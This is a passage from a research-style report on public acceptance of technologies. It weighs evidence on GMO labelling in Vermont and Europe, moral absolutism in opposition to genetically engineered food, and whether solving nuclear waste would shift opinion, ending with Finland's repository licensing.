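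Opposition may have been at a peak in March 2016, when the US Senate was voting on whether to block Vermont's law. If that debate had raised opposition, it would have fallen again afterwards with or without labels. Kolodinsky and Lusk reply that Vermont had no ballot campaign, and that Vermonters were about as likely to seek or notice information about GMOs before the labels as after. But Adalja and colleagues interviewed leaders of Vermont Right to Know, a coalition that had campaigned around the state after the law passed.

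The difference in questions also makes it harder to assume that the two averages would have moved in parallel without the labels. For example, a news story about seed patents might turn people against GMOs in general without making them worry about the food they eat.

An effect this large is also hard to explain when so few people noticed the label. If the label worked only on the third of Vermonters who remembered seeing one, they would have had to move by an average of 0.84 points each to produce the raw estimate, and by almost 1.8 to produce the headline estimate. But Thomas and colleagues report that when Kolodinsky and two colleagues asked Vermonters about the label, only about 4% of the whole sample said it had affected their preferences and purchases. Perhaps people were reassured to know that companies had to disclose GMOs, whether or not they read the packet. Kolodinsky and Lusk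 suggest that a sense of control or trust might explain their result, but they did not measure either.

Lusk warns that the study shows a drop in opposition, not support for GMO food. After labelling, Vermont's average was 3.617, still on the opposed side of the scale's midpoint.

### What shoppers did

Sales records avoid some of these problems because they cover thousands of shops every week and don't depend on how anyone words a question. Adalja and colleagues used them to compare breakfast cereal sales in Vermont with those in a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mixture of counties in Maine whose sales had moved in step with Vermont's. Maine had also passed a labelling law, but it would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones, and they never did.

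In the six months after July 2016, the market share of GMO cereals in Vermont did not change detectably relative to synthetic Vermont's. The central estimate was a rise of 1.7 percentage points, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 2. The share of cereals with a voluntary non-GMO label did not change detectably either. Adalja told Chicago Booth Review (*Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales*, 2022) that the result made sense in hindsight, because shoppers who cared had been using the voluntary label for years.

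Vermonters had changed what they bought before the labels arrived. After the bill passed the House in May 2013, non-GMO cereals gained 1.55 percentage points more of the market in Vermont than in synthetic Vermont. This was a large gain, since non-GMO cereals made up only about 4% of cereal sales in the states that debated labels. New non-GMO cereals also sold better where more people searched for "GMO" online, and searches jumped when a state considered a labelling law, even if the proposal failed. *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, links 36% of the uptake of new non-GMO products to such differences in awareness. People who already disliked GMOs probably searched more too, as the 2021 version acknowledges, so 36% may overstate the effect of the debates.

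There is therefore better evidence that the labelling campaign alarmed shoppers than that the label did. Years of argument about whether shoppers should be warned about GMO food led some of them to buy non-GMO products.

Another team did find an effect on canned soup sales in July 2016. Penn State's *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases* reports a comparison of Vermont with Oregon and Washington by Linlin Fan and colleagues. Sales of GMO-labelled soup fell by 5.9%, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5% and of organic products by 1.7%. After the law lapsed, soup sales rose by 6%. If that rise is relative to July's low, sales returned almost to their starting level. Fan suggested that people had grown more comfortable with GMO food, but they may have stopped thinking about it.

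The label's wording can't explain the fall. Grow's *The Food Label Effect* points out that the manufacturer had introduced its labels nationwide months earlier, so soup buyers in Oregon and Washington had the same information. Of the three states, only Vermont had a new law and a burst of local news about it.

The soup figures are also sensitive to how they are calculated. In their 2020 working paper, Thomas and colleagues compared July with only the five weeks before it, and found a 5.4% fall followed by a recovery of only 0.9% by mid-September. The soup's price in Vermont had risen relative to the other two states, by about 5% in July and 10% afterwards, so they adjusted for price to isolate the law's effect. Sales after the law lapsed were about 12% below their starting point without that adjustment and about 4% below with it.

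The working paper also conflicts with the cereal study. It found that non-GMO sales in Vermont fell by 3.5% relative to Oregon and Washington after the governor signed the law, while Adalja and colleagues found that they rose relative to Maine. The choice of comparison states may explain the difference, because Oregon and Washington had held their own votes on labels, which probably led shoppers there to buy more non-GMO food. *Do Labels Make a Difference* (Pazuniak, 2018) compared breakfast foods in Vermont and Oregon and found no significant change in prices or sales.

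These sales studies provide little evidence of how shoppers treat a labelled product next to an unlabelled one. The soup carried the same label in all three states, and Adalja and colleagues relied on company announcements to decide which cereals had labels. Thomas and colleagues report store visits suggesting that Kellogg's still had not labelled its products in November 2018, so some cereals counted as labelled in Adalja's study may have had no label.

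Still, the results differ greatly from what people had told researchers they would do. According to Adalja and colleagues, participants in earlier surveys and laboratory experiments were typically willing to pay over 40% more to avoid GMO ingredients. In shops, the largest estimated effect is a 6% drop in sales of one product during one month.

### A national label that few people look for

The federal law that replaced Vermont's took effect in January 2022. It uses the word "bioengineered" for GMO food, and companies can disclose that a food is bioengineered in words, with a green symbol, through a QR code or by inviting shoppers to send a text message. The law exempts highly refined foods in which tests can no longer detect the modified DNA.

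In *The effect of the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*, Caputo, Kilders and Lusk tested the formats in November 2021 by asking 2,004 Americans to make hypothetical choices between packs of romaine lettuce at different prices. The choices show how much less people would pay for bioengineered lettuce than for conventional lettuce. The table compares the three groups that differed only in the bioengineered lettuce's disclosure, and separates people who had read background information from those who had declined it.

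| Disclosure on the bioengineered lettuce | Discount, people who declined the information | Discount, people who read it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | $3.73 | $2.21 |
| Symbol | $2.48 | $0.98 |
| QR code | $0.58 | $0.85 |

These are small groups of roughly 100 to 160 people, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But the pattern casts doubt on the hope that disclosure builds trust. People who had declined the information penalised bioengineered lettuce heavily when they could read that it was bioengineered, and much less when that fact was behind a QR code, which only about 5% of them scanned. People who had read the information were more tolerant, but they had chosen to read it, so they may have been more open-minded to begin with.

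Caputo and colleagues write that people sometimes valued gene-edited and bioengineered lettuce above conventional lettuce. In their tables, this is true only of gene-edited lettuce, which is altered with a newer and more precise technique. People valued bioengineered lettuce less than conventional lettuce in all eight versions of the test. The experiment had no unlabelled bioengineered lettuce, so it can compare label formats but can't show whether labelling lowers or raises acceptance.

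Since then, most shoppers seem to have ignored the label. In a 2025 IFIC survey, 10% of Americans said they looked for "bioengineered" when shopping, compared with 30% for "non-GMO" and 41% for "natural". A label that few people look for is unlikely to reassure or alarm them, and the same may apply to labels on AI-generated content. A University of Kentucky project set out to measure the federal label's effect on sales using supermarket records, but almost all the sales evidence still comes from Vermont.

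In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that food can contain modified genetic material even when tests can't detect it (University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*). A lower court has since struck down the exemption for undetectable material, along with the QR-code and text-message options, with effect from 1 January 2028 (Haynes Boone, *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*, 2026). More foods will then need a label that people can read on the packet. Because the change will reach every state on the same day, researchers will have no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

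### Europe's labels and the food that vanished

The European Union adopted a stricter system in 2004. Companies must label food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GMO. The rule also covers refined oil in which no test could find modified DNA. Each firm in the supply chain must tell the next one in writing which products contain GMOs and keep the records for five years, so officials can trace an ingredient from farm to shelf. Meat and milk from animals that ate GMO feed need no label.

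The European Commission hoped these rules would restore public confidence, which the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis had badly damaged in the 1990s. It also wanted to start approving GMO crops again. Several governments had been blocking new approvals since the late 1990s and would not stop until Europe had rules on labelling and traceability.

British shoppers had already bought labelled GMO food in large quantities. In 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a tomato purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes. It cost less per gram than the ordinary kind, and shoppers had bought about 1.8 million cans by late 1997. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GMO potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Sales fell in the uproar that followed, and the supermarkets dropped the purée in 1999. The cans were labelled throughout, so the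 label didn't put people off at first, but it also didn't prevent the later fall in sales.

By then Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour and other large chains were promising to remove GMO ingredients from their own-brand food. Manufacturers did the same, and when the stricter rules arrived in 2004 there was little left on the shelves to label. Gruère, Carter and Farzin, cited by Thomas and colleagues, compared the EU with Canada, where labelling is voluntary. They found that compulsory labels reduce consumers' choice in countries where distrust is high, because manufacturers switch ingredients to avoid the label.

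A firm can have good reason to replace GMO ingredients rather than label them, even if most of its customers don't care. Suppose a company sells a million packets of biscuits at a profit of 20 cents each, and switching to non-GMO soya would add half a cent to the cost of each packet, or $5,000 in total. If a GMO label would drive away 5% of buyers, keeping the old recipe would cost the company $10,000 in lost profit. The company therefore switches, and the 95% who would have kept buying the biscuits never see the label. Thomas and colleagues report that something similar happened on a smaller scale in the United States, where manufacturers responded to Vermont's labelling law by replacing sugar from GMO beets with cane sugar, and beet sugar ended up selling at a 13% discount.

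European opinion did not recover in the years after the rules took effect. In 2010, about two-thirds of people told Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, that GMOs in food worried them, slightly more than in 2005, and opponents of GMO food outnumbered supporters by roughly three to one. Worry may have eased by 2019, when only 27% picked GMO ingredients from a list of possible food concerns, fewer than picked antibiotic residues or pesticides. But picking from a list is different from answering a direct question, so the size of the change is unclear.

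Opinion of GMO food might have been even worse without the labelling rules. The polls also can't show whether seeing labelled food reassures people, since most Europeans rarely came across any. The rules did give Europeans confidence that unlabelled food was almost free of GMOs, which made it easy to keep avoiding them.

### Attitudes, purchases or neither

Compulsory labels in Vermont probably changed neither opposition nor sales by much. Opposition may have fallen a little, but the evidence for that is one state's average, which had returned to its old level within a year. The fall in soup sales was brief and seems to have come from publicity. Companies had spent millions to prevent a collapse in sales that did not happen, so the theory that labels act as warnings did badly at predicting how American shoppers would respond. The theory that labels restore trust did slightly better, but any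 fall in opposition was small even on a generous reading, and nobody has shown that trust caused it.

Food companies caused larger changes than the labels did, by withdrawing products or changing recipes before most shoppers could react. When a company removes GMO ingredients to avoid the label, people buy less GMO food, so acceptance measured by purchases falls even if nobody has changed their mind.

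Vermont's legislators also listed religious and moral objections among the reasons for their labelling law. For someone who thinks altering genes is wrong in itself, a label makes GMO food easier to refuse.

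## Can people who say "no matter what" be persuaded?

Better safety tests don't address the objection of someone who thinks altering genes is wrong in itself. Psychologists have asked opponents of GMO food whether they would want it banned however large the benefits and however small the risks, and most say they would. This is called consequence-insensitive opposition. If they mean it literally, reducing the risks won't change their position, and a forecast of acceptance that counts them as persuadable will be much too high.

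### A question about things people refuse to trade

The question comes from research on values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. The psychologists Baron and Spranca called these "protected values" in 1997, and others call them sacred values. For example, many people want a market in human organs to stay illegal even if it would leave both buyers and sellers better off, and some find even weighing the benefits offensive. Someone who cares deeply about a forest might accept a road through it if the road saved enough lives, but someone who holds the forest sacred would refuse whatever the benefits.

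Scott, Inbar and Rozin adapted Baron and Spranca's questions for *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016). In the summer of 2013, they asked Americans whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They also asked whether allowing a little of it was as wrong as allowing twice as much, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved.

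Scott and colleagues dropped 56 people who gave contradictory answers. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64%) were opponents. They call the 366 opponents who wanted a ban no matter what moral absolutists. This group made up 71% of opponents and 46% of the 803.

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found even higher shares among 1,599 people in three countries. The data seem to be older than the paper, because the breakdown of each country's public in their 2019 conference slides, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, gives almost the same percentages. The first three columns below come from the slides and the last from the paper.

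| Country | Do not oppose | Oppose, but not "no matter what" | Oppose "no matter what" | Share of opponents who say "no matter what" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

In the United States, overall opposition had barely changed since 2013, but the share of opponents who were absolutists was ten percentage points higher. Opponents' views may have hardened, or the two online samples may have differed.

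Absolutists differ from other opponents. Inbar and colleagues found them less willing to eat GMO food, more supportive of restricting it and more willing to campaign against it. But people may also agree with sweeping statements too readily. When Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72% of people wanted them prohibited no matter what. A question about an everyday nuisance, such as a badly placed car park, would have helped to distinguish sacred values from ordinary strong dislike.

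### Do absolutists ignore harm?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein thought the absolutists had described themselves wrongly, and reanalysed the 2013 data in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They reasoned that if absolutists really ignored consequences, their perception of GMO food's risk should predict little about how strictly they wanted to regulate it. But perceived risk was the best predictor of absolutists' support for restrictions, with a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.08 for disgust, which Scott and colleagues had stressed. The weight of risk was 0.41 among non-absolutists, so absolutists' views on regulation were tied more closely to perceived harm than non-absolutists' were.

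Gray and Schein call this absolutism hypothetical because someone who believes that GMO food causes cancer can't seriously imagine a version with great benefits and minor risks. She answers about food that she thinks causes cancer. They compare the question to asking whether child prostitution should be banned no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because of the harm to children, so the answer doesn't show that they are indifferent to harm.

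The original researchers replied that they had never claimed absolutists see no harm. A protected value is a refusal to trade, and people can refuse because they think the harm is so bad. The researchers also disputed Gray and Schein's estimate that perceived risk explained 24 times as much of the variation as disgust did in the whole sample, and over 30 times as much among absolutists. People who find GMO food disgusting also tend to find it risky, and this calculation attributes nearly all of the overlap to risk. Dividing the overlap between the two reduces the ratio for the whole sample to about four.

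A correlation between opposing GMO food and thinking it is dangerous can't show which came first. People may oppose the food because they think it is dangerous, or think it is dangerous because they already dislike it, as the affect heuristic would predict. A safety fix has a good chance of persuading the first group but is unlikely to persuade the second.

The role of disgust matters less for a forecast, but it affects which messages might work. Scott and colleagues had people read about someone eating genetically modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk and rate their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, suspected that such results depended on the answers people could choose from. They randomly divided 922 Americans into three groups and asked how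 they felt when thinking about genetic engineering for food.

When the only choices were "angry" and "disgusted", 73% of absolutists chose disgusted. With twelve choices, 7% chose "grossed out", while 27% chose suspicious and 22% worried. When people could write whatever they liked, only 4% used a word for disgust. Cusimano and colleagues make the stronger case, since a choice between two emotions can't show that people feel either one.

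Cusimano and colleagues found that 60% of absolutists wrote only about harm and risk in their written answers, minutes after agreeing that GMO food should be banned however minor the risks. Perhaps they were giving a respectable reason for a gut feeling, as the students did with the teacher's accent. But it is at least as likely that they took "no matter what" to mean that they were strongly against it. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* argues that lay people oppose GMO food because they think it unsafe and of dubious value, and that this offers a clear way to ease opposition. That would work only if people believed the reassurance, and a text about safety often fails to change even their ratings of risk.

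### Mild opponents say it too

If saying "no matter what" were a sign of a sacred value, people who are only mildly opposed should rarely say it. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, tested this in a representative survey of 636 Germans, 76% of whom opposed genetically engineered crops for food. They used three absolutist statements like those of Scott and colleagues and wrote opposite versions for supporters, for instance that such crops should be allowed however great the risks.

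Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 of the three statements, and supporters with 1.42. Strong opponents averaged 2.65, and the 42% of opponents who opposed the crops only moderately still averaged 1.97. Many people therefore endorse absolute statements even though they place their own views near the middle of the scale.

Jauernig and colleagues also asked about the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Two-thirds of opponents found it acceptable to divert the train, compared with 79% of supporters. Opponents were a little more inclined to follow rules regardless of the outcome, but most were willing to weigh the number of deaths in this case.

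More opponents than supporters said they would give five euros to a group campaigning for their side (35% against 24%). Jauernig and colleagues see this as a sign of greater commitment, though they add that opponents also trusted their campaign groups more. Five euros is a small sum for someone defending a sacred value, and nobody had to pay, yet nearly two-thirds of opponents declined. German opponents thus seem firmer than supporters, but less firm than their absolute statements suggest.

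### Asking absolutists for exceptions

A more direct test is to ask absolutists whether they would ever make an exception. Gabi Waldhof and Yoel Inbar, who also worked on the 2016 study, did this. *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization About Genetically Engineered Food* (Waldhof, 2023) reports that 60% of 3,025 Germans opposed genetically engineered crops, and that 81% of those opponents wanted them prohibited regardless of risks and benefits. Among supporters, 31% said the crops should be allowed however great the risks and minor the benefits. Few people can believe that literally, so some of those who agreed must not have meant exactly what they said.

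Waldhof and Inbar suspected that absolutist opposition reflects "incomplete thinking", an idea from earlier work by Baron. People will agree that all apples are red even though they have seen green ones, because they picture a typical apple and don't look for exceptions. The researchers therefore gave each of the 1,468 absolutist opponents one of four tasks that prompted them to think of exceptions.

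| Task | Opponents who named or accepted an exception |
|---|---|
| Tick any of six circumstances that would make the crops acceptable | 98% |
| Choose reasons for opposing the crops, most of which left room for exceptions | 59% |
| Write down circumstances in which permitting the crops could be necessary | about 52% |
| Try to imagine benefits large enough to justify the crops, and write them down | about 31% |

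The results for the two writing tasks leave out everyone who wrote nothing, could think of nothing or repeated their objections. The 31% may still be slightly too high, because a person can name a benefit without agreeing that it would justify the crops.

The 98% is the least trustworthy figure. The most popular box, "saves human lives", got 64%, but a list of boxes encourages people to tick something. Waldhof also gave absolutist supporters a list of things that might make the crops unacceptable, and only 48% ticked "kills humans". The others presumably didn't think deaths were acceptable, and probably just ticked one or two boxes and stopped.

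The reasons people chose in the second task are more informative. There, 41% said only that they could not imagine any acceptable situation, and Waldhof treats them as truly insensitive to consequences. Gray and Schein's objection applies to them too, since people who can't imagine a benefit might still be willing to weigh one. Another 29% said that the benefits are large enough in some situations, but that people can't recognise those situations, so it is best never to allow the crops. Because this group distrusts human judgement, a regulator with a good record might persuade them, at least in principle, while another study of the crops might not.

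Waldhof concludes that "no matter what" expresses a strong moral belief, not a literal view on policy, which seems right for most people who say it. The same caution about taking answers literally applies to surveys, covered in a later section, in which people name occupations they want closed to AI. But people who would allow an exception in principle may still not accept the technology in general. For example, someone who would allow an engineered crop to end a famine may still want to keep engineered sweetcorn out of the supermarket.

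### Which arguments moved them

Scott and colleagues ran a pilot study with 355 people recruited online. Some read and rated ten arguments for GMO food before answering the questions about absolutism, and the rest did so afterwards. Two of the arguments described large benefits for the world's poor, such as preventing blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. Absolutists made up 29% of the people who read the arguments first and 35% of the rest. The difference could easily be chance, and Scott and colleagues took it as a sign that absolutists reject even strong arguments. But the study was small, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 16 points in the share of absolutists to a rise of about 4, so the arguments could have persuaded nobody or nearly half of the absolutists.

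The 2019 slides by Inbar and colleagues give the most relevant result because they compare different kinds of argument. One chart shows the percentage of absolutists who changed their minds under each of four labels. The slide lists the labels as playing God, naturalness, safety and moral counter, and the values as 9%, 18%, 15% and 31%. If both lists are in the same order, 15% changed their minds after an argument about safety and 31% after the moral counter-argument. Only the last pairing has independent support. According to the talk's full title, opposition "responds specifically to moral countering", which would make no sense if the moral counter-argument had scored the lowest.

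The slides don't give the wording of the arguments or the number of people who read each one. "Moral counter" could mean a rebuttal of the claim that genetic engineering is immoral, or a moral case for it, such as the lives it might save. With 100 absolutists per argument, a gap between 15% and 31% would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with 50 it would be borderline. The chart also has no comparison group that read no argument. Some people change their answers when asked a second time, so part of each percentage may be unrelated to the argument.

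The experiment doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. The 2025 paper's summary covers only how common absolutism is and what correlates with it. Inbar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2022 working paper by the same three researchers, *What, if anything, changes moral absolutist opposition to genetically engineered food?*, which is probably the write-up. Its title is more doubtful than the talk's. Until someone publishes the full results, the 31% is only a promising lead.

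Teaching people about the technology may also help. Neuroscience News' *Would you eat genetically modified food if you understood the science* describes four studies in which Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues found that greater knowledge of GM technology led to more positive attitudes. The studies covered scepticism in general, though, and absolutists may be harder to teach. Jauernig and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most extreme opponents of GMO food thought they knew more about it than others did, but scored lower on genetics.

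Some refusals may be political. Nawaz and Satterfield (2022), in *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, surveyed 1,478 people in the United States and Canada about gene editing in farming. They offered trade-offs, such as more gene editing in return for less pesticide, and let people refuse to choose. People who were critical of industrial food systems were the most likely to oppose gene editing absolutely. They might think the technology would entrench a kind of farming they want to end, in which case using less pesticide on the same farms wouldn't address their objection. Their objection would still be about consequences, specifically who controls food, which safety tests don't measure.

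### How far to lower a forecast

The number of opponents a safety fix could persuade depends heavily on whether absolutists mean what they say. In Waldhof's data, about 602 out of 1,000 Germans oppose the crops, and 485 of those say "no matter what". If none of the 485 can be persuaded, a safety fix could win over at most 117 people. If only the 41% of them who can't imagine an acceptable case are unpersuadable, it could win over about 403.

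For a fix that only reduces risk, the lower figure is probably closer. Suppose the 2019 results apply to these Germans, and the 9% who changed their minds after reading the weakest argument would have done so after reading anything. Beyond that 9%, the safety argument changes the minds of 6% of absolutists, or 29 people, which raises the number who might be persuaded from 117 to 146. The moral counter-argument instead changes the minds of 22% beyond the 9%, or 107 people, which raises the number from 117 to 224. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many people would change their minds after reading anything, and people who drop "no matter what" don't necessarily become supporters.

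A company planning a safety fix can fairly safely assume that the fix will win over almost none of the people who say "no matter what", but it would be wrong to assume that nothing could persuade them. The survey question mentions only risks and benefits, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a change in who owns the seeds, or to a label that lets them refuse the food. Surveys that ask only about risk will miss people who would accept a technology if they had more control over it.

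The absolutists also have disproportionate influence in a dispute because they are more willing to campaign. If a safety fix wins over the other opponents, polls will show that opposition has fallen, but most of the people who write to legislators and attend public meetings may still be opposed.

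## Would solving the waste problem win over opponents of nuclear power?

Nuclear reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Several countries plan to bury it deep underground, but none has put any in a permanent repository, so power companies keep it in pools and casks, usually beside the reactors. Opponents of nuclear power have complained about this for decades. Pollsters have asked them what they would think if someone solved the problem, and Finland has now almost solved it, so opponents' predictions can be compared with what happened.

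### What opponents said in 2008

In February and March 2008, Eurobarometer interviewers questioned 26,746 people in the 27 countries then in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Attitudes towards radioactive waste* (2008), 44% favoured nuclear power and 45% opposed it. The interviewers then asked the opponents what they would think "if there was a permanent and safe solution" for managing the waste. Of these, 39% said they would favour nuclear power, 48% said they would still oppose it, and 8% volunteered that they didn't think there was a solution. The rest didn't know.

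The answers imply that solving the waste problem would raise support from 44% to about 62% and cut opposition from 45% to about 27%, a shift of about 17.6 points (39% of 45).

Support would rise least where opposition was strongest. The share of opponents who said they would switch ranged from 13% in Austria to 60% in the Netherlands, and was above half in only seven countries, all of which had nuclear plants. If everyone who said they would switch did so, support would rise from 14% to 24% in Austria, where about eight in ten people opposed nuclear power, and from 55% to about 80% in the Netherlands.

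Pollsters had asked much the same question in 2005, when 37% of opponents said they would switch. By the later poll, opposition had fallen by 10 points, and the people who stopped opposing nuclear power were presumably the easiest to persuade. If those who said yes were a fixed group waiting for a repository, their share of the remaining opponents should have shrunk, but it rose slightly. The addition of Romania and Bulgaria to the sample can't explain the rise, because opponents there were less willing to switch than average. Perhaps roughly two in five opponents will say yes to a reasonable-sounding hypothetical, whoever they are.

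The question's wording probably encouraged switching too. It asked opponents to imagine a permanent and safe solution, and someone who fears accidents could easily take "safe" to mean that nuclear power in general would be safe. Most of those who said they would switch moved only to "fairly in favour" (30% of opponents), while 9% of opponents chose "totally in favour". The 8% who rejected the premise had to volunteer that answer, so more people may have shared their doubts but said they would stay opposed.

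### What opponents bring up themselves

Americans who explain their opposition in their own words mention waste much less often. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports a survey in which 5,085 adults gave the main reason for their view. Among those against building more plants, 44% cited safety concerns, such as the risk of a catastrophe. Only 14% mentioned toxic waste, and the same share mentioned the environment in general.

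The choice of figure makes a large difference to a forecast. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* puts opposition at 35% of Americans in March 2025. If 14% of those opponents changed sides, support would rise by about 5 points, and if 39% did, by about 14. The actual share could be higher than 14%, because someone whose main fear is an accident might accept that risk once the waste problem was solved. It could also be lower, since people who name waste first may have other objections that would keep them opposed.

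Most people say nuclear waste concerns them when pollsters ask about it. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), 72% of Americans said that waste disposal concerned them a lot or somewhat, but 58% of the same sample supported nuclear power. The two figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of Americans must both support nuclear power and worry about its waste. More than half of supporters therefore have the concern that a repository is supposed to remove.

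The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) also asked people to explain their opinions. Opponents mostly expressed a general sense of danger, and the word "dangerous" stood out in their answers. Waste came up less than safety. This fits the older research on dread. If concern about waste is part of a broader feeling that the technology is dangerous, building a repository would leave much of that feeling in place.

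### American support rose without a repository

The United States has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, and its plan to build one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada stalled partly because Nevadans distrusted the federal government. Support for nuclear power has risen anyway.

| Pollster | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Favour using nuclear energy | 57% (1994), 55% (2023) | 61% (2025) |
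| Pew Research Center | Favour more nuclear plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Bisconti | Favour using nuclear energy | About half (1983) | 77% (2026) |
| ecoAmerica | Support nuclear power | 49% (2018) | 58% (2026) |

Three of the four polls found support at about six in ten. Bisconti's had 77% in favour and 23% opposed, a higher level of support partly because her figures leave nobody undecided. Only 35% of her respondents felt strongly, with 30% in favour and 5% against.

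The series also show different long-run trends. Bisconti's shows support growing over four decades. Gallup found an even split in 2001, 62% in favour in 2010 and a majority against in 2016, so its 2025 figure is a return to an earlier high.

ecoAmerica found that concern about nuclear waste fell by 12 points between 2018 and 2026, although nobody had solved the problem. Concern about health and safety fell by 7. One explanation is the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge risks by their overall feelings about something. In that case, growing support reduced the worry about waste, whereas the Eurobarometer question assumes that less worry would increase support. Warmer feelings can't be the whole explanation, though, because concern about the cost of nuclear power rose by 5 points over the same period. That increase seems to reflect the newest American reactors, in Georgia, which went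 far over budget.

Support for nuclear power in general also doesn't mean that people would accept a reactor nearby. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53% opposed building a plant in their area and 45% were in favour. The gap was wider in the five polls from 2001 to 2007, when opponents led by 13 to 29 points. In a Bisconti poll, 70% said it would be acceptable to add a small modular reactor, a compact design, beside the existing plant nearest to their home. But for many Americans the nearest plant is far away, so this question measures something closer to support for nuclear power in general.

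### Prices, war, climate and party

If nobody solved the waste problem, something else must have changed people's minds. High energy prices may have started the rise in support, but they don't explain why it continued as worry about energy eased. Gallup notes that opposition reached a majority in 2016, when gas was cheap, and that support started to rise after inflation took off in 2021. But the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while opinion on nuclear power went from an even split to 61% in favor.

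Prices could still matter to individuals. Among people who told Bisconti that energy was a very serious problem, 44% strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. But some of them may have supported nuclear power first, since people who like an energy source have a reason to think the country needs more of it.

Climate change is the reason supporters give most often, and 40% of those who told Pew Research Center that they wanted more plants said that nuclear power was clean or low-carbon. The European Commission also credited climate change with the rise in European support between 2005 and 2008, though it didn't test this explanation. But American support for wind and solar power fell by more than 10 points between 2020 and 2025, while support for nuclear power rose by 16. If growing concern about emissions had caused that rise, support for wind and solar power probably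 wouldn't have fallen. Republicans account for most of the fall, though, so climate change may still explain why Democrats became more supportive of nuclear power.

Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the rise in support for nuclear power. The Trump administration has promoted nuclear power heavily, and Gallup found that between 2023 and 2025 support rose by 12 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, the two groups that drove the overall increase. But over the longer period that Pew Research Center covered, support rose by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. Gallup also found that the share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power was 10 points higher in 2026 than in 2021. Partisanship might have boosted the latest figures, but the rise began in both parties under a Democratic president.

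Europe offers better evidence that fear of shortages mattered. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the continent lost much of its gas supply and prices soared. In Finland, the share of people who wanted more nuclear power rose from 50% in autumn 2021 to 65% a year later, according to *Suomalaisten energia-asenteet 2025* ("Finns' energy attitudes", 2025), from the Finnish energy industry's association, Energiateollisuus. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, 59% of Germans told pollsters for the broadcaster ARD that this was the wrong decision and 34% that it was right, even though the country had not chosen a site for a waste repository.

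The effects of prices and security on support for nuclear power can't be separated, because the war in Ukraine affected both. Sweden is even harder to interpret because its government approved a repository at Forsmark in January 2022, four weeks before the invasion. A rise in Swedish support that year could be due to either event.

Each of these explanations is about how much people think they need nuclear power, rather than about fixing an objection. A comparison of messages gives weak evidence for the same pattern. In 2025 Bisconti showed people a graph in which nuclear plants ran at full output much more of the time than other kinds of power plant. Strong support rose from 29% to 44%, and opposition fell from 28% to 15%. In 2026 she instead tried eight statements, four of them about safety, including one about reusing nuclear waste. People rated them highly, but strong support rose only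 from 30% to 33%.

She suspects that the safety statements reminded people of danger, and that people trust data more than words. Her surveys can't be used to separate these explanations, because the two versions differed in both format and content. Neither version had a comparison group, and people who have just seen a persuasive graph may guess what the pollster hopes to hear when they are asked the same question again.

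### Finland digs a repository

Finland is the closest to a real test, because it has gone further than any other country towards solving the waste problem. Parliament approved a waste repository in principle in 2001, by 159 votes to 3. The site is Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto in Eurajoki, a municipality that already had nuclear reactors. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's two nuclear power producers, began digging there in 2004 and received a construction licence in 2015.

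World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) describes how Posiva will seal spent fuel in iron and copper canisters, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and place them in tunnels about 430 metres down in the bedrock. Posiva will then fill the tunnels with more clay. The repository is meant to contain the radioactive material for at least 100,000 years.

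On 4 August 2026 the Finnish nuclear safety regulator, STUK, concluded that Posiva's spent fuel repository met the legal safety requirements. The government granted the operating licence in October (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). It allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel in about 3,300 canisters, which will take until the 2120s. Burial cannot begin until STUK carries out a final inspection, and Posiva has given no start date.

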